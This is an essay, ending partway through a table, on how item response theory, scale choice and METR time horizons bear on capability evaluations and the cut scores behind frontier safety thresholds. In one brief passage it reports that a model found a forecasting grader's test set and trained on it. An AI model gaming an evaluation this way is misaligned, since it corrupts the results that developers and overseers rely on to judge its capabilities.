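# Keeping capability thresholds valid as AI models change

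## How difficulty depends on the model being tested

Developers and outside institutes run capability evaluations to test what AI models can do. Frontier companies use the results to decide which safeguards a new model needs before release, and they use similar results to choose training tasks for the next one. Both decisions depend on how hard a task is, and no task is equally hard for every model. Programming problems that every model failed two years ago may be routine today, and the newer models would then all score too high on a test of such problems for it to distinguish between them. Examiners in education have long faced this problem, because they have to compare pupils who sat different papers in different years. Their main solution is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test takers' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together, from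 the record of who answered which questions correctly.

A security test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, shows how much difficulty can depend on the model. The tested model receives 50 categories of crashes in an old version, Firefox 147, and has to turn one of them into an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to run code of the attacker's choosing. It succeeds if the exploit reads a secret and copies it to another directory. Each model gets five attempts per category, or 250 in total. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that found the crashes, nearly always fails. Before the task became a formal test, Anthropic had seen it produce an exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 131 times (52.4%) and Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded 245 times (98.0%), according to the Mythos 5.1 system card (2026), the testing report that accompanies the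 model.

If each of the three models attempted the task once more, another failure by Opus 4.6 would add little information. Everyone would expect it, and the model could be just short of the required skill or nowhere near it. Another success by Mythos 5.1 would add about as little, since that model could be somewhat above the level of the task or far above it. The outcome is uncertain only for Opus 5, so either result would change the estimate of its ability.

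An item's difficulty and the gap it shows between models also depend on what the examiner counts as a pass. Anthropic gives half marks for control of the processor's registers, a step short of running arbitrary code. If that step counted as a pass, Opus 5 would pass 87.2% of the time and Claude Mythos 5 90.0%. In the same attempts, they achieved full exploits 52.4% and 88.4% of the time, respectively.

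### The table of models by items

*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes the data from such tests as a table, whether the test takers are pupils or language models. Each row is a test taker, each column is an item (a single test question or task), and each cell records whether the answer was right. Most cells are empty, since no pupil takes every test and nobody runs every model on every benchmark. This makes plain averages misleading. A model's average depends on which items it was given, and an item's average depends on which models attempted it, so an item looks hard if only weak models have tried it.

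IRT estimates both sets of numbers at once. In the version that matters most here, the two-parameter logistic model, the probability P that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, its estimated position on the scale that the items measure; b is the item's difficulty, a position on the same scale; and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the pass rate climbs as ability passes the difficulty. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted this formula, one benchmark at a time, to the results of 102 language models on six common benchmarks.

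A model at θ = 0 passes an item with a = 1 and b = 1 about 27% of the time, which is 1/(1 + e). At θ = 1 the exponent is zero, so the pass rate is 50% whatever the value of a. At θ = 3 it is 88%. The table adds an easier item and a harder one, both with a = 1.

| | Item with b = −1 | Item with b = 1 | Item with b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at θ = 0 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Model at θ = 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
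| Model at θ = 3 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

When people call a task hard, they conflate its difficulty with its pass rate, which the table separates. The middle item has a difficulty of b = 1 in every row, but its pass rate rises from 27% to 88% because pass rate depends on both the model and the item. Real benchmarks often pair models with items whose difficulty is far from the model's ability. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a more elaborate version of the formula to 12 models and 41,871 benchmark items. They found items with difficulties as low as 1.0 paired with models whose abilities were above 3.0, which roughly corresponds to the bottom cell of the middle column.

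The formula also changes how large a gain looks. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 scored 36 percentage points above Opus 5, and Mythos 5.1 scored less than 10 points above Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as a small increase. Solving the formula for ability gives θ − b = ln(P/(1 − P))/a, and with a = 1 both steps are about 1.9 units. Another value of a would scale both equally. The estimate for the second step is somewhat uncertain because Mythos 5.1 failed only five times. With ten failures, the step would be about 1.1 units.

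Differences in discrimination can even reverse which of two tests is harder. To compute its Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI fits the same curve to whole benchmarks, treating each as a single item with a fractional score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore harder than WeirdML for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one, so which benchmark is harder depends on the model.

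All this rests on assumptions that are less secure for AI models than for schoolchildren. The formula assumes that one number can describe each model's ability and that, once that number is known, the model's answers are independent of one another. If both assumptions hold, item parameters do not depend on which test takers supplied the data, and abilities do not depend on which items the test takers answered. Truong and colleagues call this invariance an aspiration and warn that it fails when items draw on several abilities or when one answer influences another. They expect particular trouble from items that are harder for some test takers than for others of equal ability, since language models differ in architecture and training far more than pupils differ in schooling.

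The Firefox test has both faults. Almost every successful run by Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, relied on the same two bugs, whatever crash it started from, so 250 attempts provide much less evidence than 250 separate items would. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two bugs as the best candidates but could not exploit them, and that without them it searched the rest more thoroughly. A single difficulty value for the Firefox task cannot explain why removing the best candidates helped one of the models.

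Researchers who rate a model's ability with a single number often know that they are simplifying. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale while stating that no single number can really capture a model's capabilities. Their fit underpredicts several Claude models' scores on a coding benchmark and overpredicts their scores on one that uses images. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) needed three factors to explain most of the variation across eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. An ability estimate always refers to a particular set of items, so it is less coherent when those items don't measure the same ability.

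### A scale with no natural zero or unit

Ability and difficulty enter the formula only through the product a(θ − b), and this leaves some freedom. Choose any positive number A and any number B, and replace θ by Aθ + B, b by Ab + B and a by a/A. Then

(a/A) × ((Aθ + B) − (Ab + B)) = a(θ − b)

and every pass probability is exactly what it was. With A = 10 and B = 130, the item at b = 1 moves to 140, the models at 0, 1 and 3 move to 130, 140 and 160, the discrimination drops to 0.1, and the predicted pass rates stay at 27%, 50% and 88%. Test results cannot favour one set of numbers over the other, any more than the weather can favour Celsius over Fahrenheit.

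So researchers have to choose the scale. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, the commonsense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting at 2.65. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the scale is arbitrary, that absolute values are meaningless by themselves, and that the two calibration points may change.

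The arbitrary choice of zero and unit does no harm within one calibration, because every comparison uses the same scale. It becomes a problem when two teams calibrate separately, or when one team calibrates in two different years. *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration* (Born, Fink and colleagues, 2019) explains that item parameters estimated on different groups of examinees are often not comparable, because each calibration sets the scale by its own convention. If the model holds for both groups, the two scales differ by the transformation above, and someone has to estimate A and B.

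Suppose an institute calibrates its test on the models of 2024 and sets their average ability to 0. In 2026 it recalibrates on a new group of models, two units more able on average, and again sets the average to 0. An item that had a difficulty of b = 1 now has a difficulty of b = −1, although the item itself has not changed. The institute also has a cut score of θ = 2, the test result it takes as the sign of a dangerous capability. If it keeps that number on the new scale, the cut score is equivalent to 4 on the old scale, so the institute has unintentionally raised its threshold by two units.

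Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's index, mostly on internal benchmarks, and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Its score of 161.98 for Mythos 5.1 therefore does not correspond to a fixed score on Epoch AI's leaderboard. Anthropic's own scores also shift slightly because it refits the whole index with more data for each new snapshot, though the company says these shifts are well within its error bars.

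### How much one answer narrows the estimate

The difference between the three models at the start has an exact measure. Item information, which statisticians know as Fisher information, is the amount by which one answer narrows the estimate of ability, and in the two-parameter model it equals

I = a²P(1 − P)

When an item's discrimination, a, is 1, the information it provides about a model's ability is p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing it. This is 0.25 when the model passes half the time, but only about 0.02 when it passes 98% or 2% of the time. The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Reducing that error to 0.2 therefore requires a total of 25, which takes 100 items that the model passes half the time, or nearly 1,300 that it passes 98% of the time.

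An item's information scales with the square of its discrimination, a, but high discrimination helps only near the item's own difficulty, b. At θ = b, an item with a = 2 gives four times the information of an item with a = 1. Two units above b, the item with a = 2 gives about 0.07 and the item with a = 1 about 0.10, because the sharper curve has flattened out. An item that separated one generation of models very well may therefore be almost useless for separating the next.

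Hofmann and colleagues show the shift in a simulated training run, in which ability climbs from −7 to +7 over 50 checkpoints. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense sentence completion, the most informative items are very easy at the start and very difficult at the end, and the two sets overlap little. Zhou and colleagues found the same effect when they picked subsets of items to rank strong models. The items with the highest discrimination separated weak models from strong ones but produced no spread among the strong models. A thousand items chosen for information gave a ranking that agreed closely with human preference (a rank correlation of 0.90), compared with 0.24 for the full set of items. The comparison covers only a handful of strong models, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction is what the formula predicts.

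Many of the tests that frontier developers use are now too easy to measure their newest models well. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped research tasks with a bounded score because they no longer separated recent models, and noted that most benchmarks in its index were below the new model's level. The shortage of hard items may also show in the error bars. For Mythos 5.1, the 95% interval extends 3.8 points below the estimate and 7.0 above it. One would expect this asymmetry from a test with many easy items and few hard ones, because it gives much better evidence of a model's minimum capability than of its maximum, which is usually the one that matters for safety.

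### Three reasons for a higher score

Suppose the pass rate on an item with a = 1 rises from 50% to 88% between one model and its successor. In the formula, θ − b has increased by two, but we can't tell from the pass rates alone whether θ rose, b fell, or both changed.

The model may have improved. If so, θ has gone up, and the successor should also do better on other items that test the same ability.

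Or this item may have become easier for reasons that have little to do with that ability, so that b has fallen relative to the other items. The training data may have included the answer. The test conditions may also have changed. On ExploitBench, another security test, Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 of the 16 flags that mark progress towards a full exploit. When the test software prompted it to continue each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61, with no change in the model. Sometimes a model finds a way round the task. In a forecasting exercise, Mythos Preview found the test set that the grader was using and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such runs, but an evaluator who hadn't noticed would have recorded a gain in forecasting.

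Total scores rarely show which of these explanations is right. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares 66 models from before November 2023 on the knowledge test MMLU with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a version designed to be harder. The newer models still scored markedly higher. The paper argues that without results for each item, nobody can tell how much of the difference reflects real capability and how much reflects saturation or leaked questions.

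The third possibility is that the meaning people attach to a score changes. A refit can change the score itself. Epoch AI notes that a model's index value may shift slightly when results for other models come in, even though its own data have not changed. People can also draw a different conclusion from the same score. Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks to rule out that a model could automate AI research. Each task had a cutoff that the model had to stay below. By the time of Mythos Preview, recent models had passed nearly all of these cutoffs. Anthropic now gives such tasks little weight and relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model. That may well be the better judgement, but a score that once counted as a warning no longer does, and someone who compares only the scores across the years will miss this change.

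### What thresholds and training sets need

In a frontier safety framework, a developer states in advance which capabilities would make stronger safeguards necessary and how it will check for them. Each of these capability thresholds describes what a model can do outside the test. Anthropic's framework, for example, has two tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques but still depends on people for large operations, while a Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new means of attack. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, though closer to Tier 2 than its predecessors, despite its 98% on the Firefox test. That result is compatible with Tier 1 because the test leaves out the browser's sandbox and other defences and starts from crashes that another model had already found, and Anthropic has not yet seen the model develop new means of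 attack. Someone must still decide which test result would indicate Tier 2, since the threshold has little practical meaning without that decision.

Pass rates are used differently in reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose solutions a program can verify, for instance by running code against tests or comparing a final number. The model attempts each task several times, the program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Many of these algorithms compare each attempt with the average for all attempts at the same task, so a task contributes nothing if every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Developers therefore look for tasks that the current model passes some of the time. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is P(1 − P), the same factor that appears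 in item information, but the task that best measures a model is not necessarily the one that improves it most. Truong and colleagues note a similar division in education, where researchers who want to raise a pupil's ability use separate methods that select exercises for what the pupil will learn from them.

The two uses therefore have conflicting requirements. A training set should change as the model improves. Once Mythos 5.1 passes a task 98% of the time, it makes sense for the developer to replace it with a harder one, and nobody needs to know how the two tasks compare. A safety threshold, however, depends on comparing results over time. If a certain result on this year's test indicates the ability to run an attack unaided, the corresponding result next year must indicate the same ability, even if the items, models and scale have all changed. Developers can maintain this meaning for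 new models by recalibrating, which means re-estimating the items or the cut score. They can also decide to accept a higher level of capability before stronger safeguards apply, but that changes the threshold itself, and calibration cannot justify the change.

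## Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

The most familiar way to describe the work in a capability threshold is by how hard it is for people. Researchers often say that a model can do tasks that take an expert an hour or a week. The IRT formula does not include this kind of difficulty. A task is hard for people if experts need a long time to do it or if few of them succeed. It is hard for a population of models if it has a high b in an IRT model fitted to their results. It is hard for one model now if that model's pass rate is low.

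| Difficulty for | Measure | When a new model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| People | Time that experts take, or the share who succeed | No change |
| A population of models | b in a fitted IRT model | No change in theory, some movement in practice |
| One model now | Its pass rate | The new model has its own pass rate, often much higher |

Only the pass rate has to change when a new model arrives. The Firefox task, for example, is no easier for a human expert now that Mythos 5.1 nearly always passes it. Difficulty for people changes only if the people or their tools change, for instance if the examiner times more experienced engineers or engineers get better tools. The value of b should stay the same if the new model is simply more able than its predecessors. It changes in a refit if some items are easier for the new model, and others harder, than earlier results would predict, because a single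 b then has to fit both old and new models.

This stability makes human completion time an attractive basis for safety thresholds. A developer who set a threshold at tasks that take an expert a month would not have to revise it with every new test. But such a threshold only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of this kind. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing.

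METR first times people on the tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the times are then combined using a geometric mean, counting only successful attempts. If one engineer finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits quantities that vary by multiples, as completion times do. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

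The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its passes and failures. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which covers about 230 tasks, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the two numbers that the fit has to find for each model. At t = h the exponent is zero and the predicted pass rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For any other pass rate P, the horizon is h × (1/P − 1)^(1/β). With β = 0.6, which is about what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, a 50% horizon of 12 hours goes with an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

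This is the two-parameter formula again, with log h as the ability θ and log t as the difficulty b, except that the slope now belongs to the model instead of the item. More importantly, ordinary IRT estimates b from the models' own results, while METR bases it on how long the task takes people, and so uses difficulty for people in place of difficulty for models.

METR calls human time a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for models. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time determined difficulty for models, GPT-5 should have passed roughly half its attempts at each of these tasks.

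This variation matters most for horizons at high reliability, because a model has to complete many of the harder tasks of a given length to pass 80% of them. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalysed METR's results with an IRT model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It concluded that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The correction lowers the whole trend but doesn't change its shape, so Moss estimates that it changes forecasts by no more than about a year.

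Another fault of the curve is that a model's estimated ability can fall when the model does better. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very short tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length, although the 80% horizon almost doubles. METR had already acknowledged in a note on the limits of time horizons (2026) that two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. Using one slope for all models largely removes the fault, and METR found that this version also best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

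Many people read more into a time horizon than even a perfect estimate would support. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works unattended, since AI agents usually finish a task several times faster. It also doesn't mean that the model can do whatever a professional does in 12 hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. The people METR times start with no knowledge of the project, so they are more like new hires than established staff.

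### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In METR's formula, difficulty rises linearly with log t, where t is human time, so every doubling of t adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) checked this against the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks.

Their simpler model still predicts difficulty from human time alone, but it replaces the straight line with a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can be flat or steep but never falls. All 26 systems share the same spline because it describes the tasks.

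Their fuller model also gives each task a difficulty of its own. In the notation used here,

b = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

where f is the spline. It gives the average difficulty of tasks with human time t, while the two effects allow a single task, or a whole family of similar tasks, to be harder or easier than its length suggests. The pass rate then follows from θ and b through an IRT curve with the same slope for every task. The results of all 26 systems therefore determine where each task lies on the scale, and human time explains part of the pattern.

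The fuller model also accounts for the similarity between repeated attempts at a task. If a system's attempts at a task were independent, as METR's method assumes, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight tasks, so Nguyen and Fithian give them less weight.

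The spline was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes an expert half an hour is only slightly harder for these systems than one that takes two minutes. So a system needs only a small gain in ability to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but a much larger one to move it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so they look the same size on METR's logarithmic chart.

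The evidence for the bend is good, but it concerns a limited group of systems. Both models predicted results on held-out task families better than a straight line did, on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the period of GPT-4. For six of these, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the spline give nearly the same estimates.

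The claim that each tenfold jump represents equal progress is therefore wrong in at least one part of the range. It may be roughly right elsewhere, but the dataset's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should continue the line. If a developer extrapolates from day-long tasks to a threshold set at month-long ones, another flat stretch could mean that models reach it much earlier than expected, and a steep one could mean that they reach it later.

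Nguyen and Fithian also took the ability estimates from their fuller statistical model and rescaled them to fit METR's chart, without converting them into human time. These rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's figures may therefore be better estimates of general ability on its tasks than of the human time those tasks take. This makes no difference for ranking models, but it matters to anyone who reads a ten-minute horizon as a statement about ten-minute tasks.

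### Errors in the human times

All of this takes the human times as given, but they are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual completion times lie within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates lie within a factor of 4. Long tasks more often have only an estimate, as Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The longest times in a noisy set are also likely to be too high, which raises the horizons of the strongest models in particular. METR's attempt to correct for the noise reduced the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 25–40%, but METR could not rule out that the noise had no effect.

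*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 29, estimated how these uncertainties affect the horizons and their doubling time. METR's method treats each human time as exact. Allowing for error in the times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, as one would expect, because a mean of successful times leaves out the people who found the task hardest.

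The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because if every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is also 2.3 times too long. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole trend up by the same distance and doesn't change its slope, which sets the doubling time.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. If METR's harder tasks tended to attract stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest, and real horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. For example, if each recorded time were the true time raised to the power 0.8, a measured doubling time of five months would correspond to a true one of four. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR, which leaves one important gap in the evidence that the doubling time is robust.

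When a threshold is set at a fixed length, such as a week of expert work, uncertainty in the horizons makes the date at which models cross it uncertain too. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, the crossing could come about five months earlier or later. That is a small error for a long-range forecast, but it could easily be longer than the gap between two model releases.

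The doubling time is also much less stable when the definition of difficulty for people changes. METR measures the task length at which a model's pass rate falls to 50%, however often people succeed at that length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR hired. By that measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period. Part of the difference may arise because, when the curves for people and for a model lie close together, a small improvement in the model moves their crossing point a long way. Even so, models would be approaching a threshold expressed as "longer tasks than people can do reliably" much faster than one expressed in hours.

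### Where difficulty for people is a poor guide

The time a task takes people predicts fairly well whether models succeed on METR's software tasks as a whole, but results in other domains are mixed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers areas such as self-driving and computer use. Its combined results suggested a trend similar to the one in software, though the data for any one benchmark were noisy. On video understanding, human time correlated little with whether models succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

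Tasks that call for judgement are another problem. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that need not take a person a week.

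*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a similar gap in data from inside AI companies. It compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work with horizons at 80% success extrapolated for the same models from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from using human time to measure difficulty. Real research may be much harder for models than self-contained tasks of the same length, but the extrapolation may also be wrong.

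Difficulty for people and difficulty for models differ most clearly on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. Anyone who judged the test's difficulty by how people did would have expected the models to do far better. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), though the environments were no easier for people than they had been at launch.

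IRT would not have helped much in March. When every model fails an item, the best-fitting value of its difficulty, b, is infinite unless the researcher adds an assumption that keeps it finite. So researchers could not have told from the March scores whether models would solve the test in eight months or eight years.

The November scores also depended on the test setup. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Fable is therefore ahead on the standard setup, but a table of each model's best published score would put Astra first. Even ranking models by such scores requires checking that the test conditions were the same.

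### Order without equal intervals

Suppose a test places three models at abilities of 1, 2 and 4. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) accepts these scores as evidence of which model is the most capable, but denies that they show the second gap is twice as large as the first.

According to Lewis, saying that a model was a big leap, or that progress is speeding up, requires an interval scale, on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement. Calling a model ten times better also requires a true zero. Exam marks have both properties only when they are treated as counts of right answers. A pupil with six right answers has 50% more than a pupil with four, but we wouldn't conclude that the first is 50% better at mathematics.

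One reader replied that even temperature is less simple than it looks. Different kinds of thermometer agree only at the points where people have calibrated them to agree, and a one-degree change is far harder to achieve near absolute zero than at room temperature. The reader argued that scientists may use a scale if it helps them predict what they care about, whether or not its units are equal in some deeper sense. Lewis's answer, in effect, is that scientists developed the temperature scale over a long period by using theory and measurement to correct each other, and that the study of AI capability has barely started that process.

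A score measures some property of the model, such as its tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly, and that property is related to the capability people care about. Lewis argues that conclusions about order require only that the score generally rises with the property and the property with the capability, but conclusions about distance require both relations to be almost exact laws.

Distances on the IRT ability scale depend on the choice of the logistic curve, so IRT does not provide the first of these laws. With a = 1, going from a 27% pass rate to 50% takes one unit of ability, and going from 50% to 88% takes two, but other curves can fit about as well. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues tried a clipped straight line in place of the logistic curve, the fit to their benchmark scores was practically the same (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). If one assumes only that pass rates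 rise with ability, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

The best defense of IRT uses the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination, so one more unit of ability raises the log-odds of a pass, ln(P/(1 − P)), by the same amount on every item. This gives the unit a definite meaning, and test results can contradict the model. Lewis grants this but argues that the unit then measures success at answering questions. If one model beats another on 99.9% of coding problems, its odds of winning are about a thousand to one, but it is not a thousand times better at coding. I find no good answer to this objection in the replies, and it applies to any test used as a proxy for something else.

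Lewis argues that time horizons don't avoid the problem, even though hours have equal units and a true zero. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute increase between these two releases would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd and infers that capability must be some other function of the horizon.

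Even on a logarithmic scale, equal steps in time horizon do not reliably represent equal gains in ability, because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. The logarithm is still the obvious scale to try. Research on human test takers suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability, so steady gains in ability would appear as exponential growth in horizons. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks from METR's codebase.

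Someone who cares mainly about economic value could accept the conclusion that Lewis rejects. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may well be worth twice as much. Lewis replies that horizons have been a loose guide to usefulness so far. While horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found productivity effects ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

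The choice of tasks can distort distances too. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single software actions, and most of the others need many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its pass rate on tasks that need ten steps in a row rises much more, from 35% to 60%. Models may therefore appear to improve faster as they progress from the short tasks to the long ones, even if their underlying improvement is steady. Lewis suggests this might explain the apparent acceleration in 2024, though a real acceleration would look much the same.

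Another reader commented that basically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis. That seems plausible for the researchers, but less so for the many people who use their charts. Lewis also concedes that people can know somewhat more than order. Most would agree that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, without having a unit of democracy. The flat stretch is a similarly modest finding. Two equally hard tasks remain equally hard on every scale that preserves order, so the near-equal difficulty of 2-minute and 30-minute tasks depends much less on the choice of scale than a precise ratio between two gaps would.

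### Which uses of a threshold need equal intervals

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold requires only a scale that puts abilities in the right order. If g is any strictly increasing function, a model's ability θ satisfies θ ≥ c exactly when g(θ) ≥ g(c). A model that reaches the cut score c on one scale therefore reaches the corresponding cut score on any other scale that preserves order. Similarly, if a developer has good evidence that one model is below a threshold and that a new model is less able in the relevant domain, it has good evidence that the new model is below the threshold too, however far apart the two models are. An error bar that lies wholly below the cut score also stays below it when the scale changes, as long as the order is preserved.

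Developers need more than a ranking to measure how far a model is from a threshold. A rule to re-test whenever a model gains one unit of ability treats all units as equally important, and so does a fixed safety margin meant to cover progress until the next test. Averaging over several domains has a similar problem, because a one-unit gain in biology can cancel a one-unit loss in cybersecurity.

Forecasts also depend on the scale. Suppose a threshold is set at a 24-hour horizon, and the next model improves on Opus 4.6 by as much as Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5. If the gain is the same number of minutes, the next model reaches about 19 hours and stays below the threshold. If the gain is the same multiple, the next model reaches about 29 hours and crosses it. A forecaster needs evidence that progress has been regular on the chosen scale and some reason to expect this to continue, but does not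 have to show that either scale is linear in real capability.

Putting an old test and a new one on a common scale uses distances from the fitted item response theory (IRT) model, so the result depends on the shape of the model's curve. It doesn't require assuming that equal distances represent equal differences in capability.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones or zones of capability directly, without combining them into one number. Capability thresholds are already such milestones. For example, Anthropic defines Tier 2 for cyberattacks by what a model can do, not by its distance from Tier 1 on a numerical scale of ability.

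## Capability thresholds and the cut scores that stand for them

A capability threshold describes something a model could do in the real world, and developers often cannot check directly whether a model has reached it. For example, they cannot let a novice try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. They rely instead on a cut score, which is a test score that stands for the threshold. When a model reaches that score, the developer has to decide which safeguards to apply, such as refusing certain requests, restricting access or halting training.

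A board that licenses doctors makes similar decisions. It wants doctors who can practise safely, and it sets a pass mark that should identify them. If next year's exam is harder, the board lowers the pass mark to keep the standard for doctors the same. But the pass mark may fall by the same amount if hospitals are short of staff and the board accepts weaker doctors, so nobody could tell from the pass marks alone whether the standard had changed.

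### Thresholds in three current frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds as one of the elements shared by twelve AI developers' policies. The wording of the thresholds varies a good deal, for example between the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework but was still applying these levels in September. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the table paraphrases them from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,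 these trigger assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant, before it reaches a critical level.

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | No threshold in the policy | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
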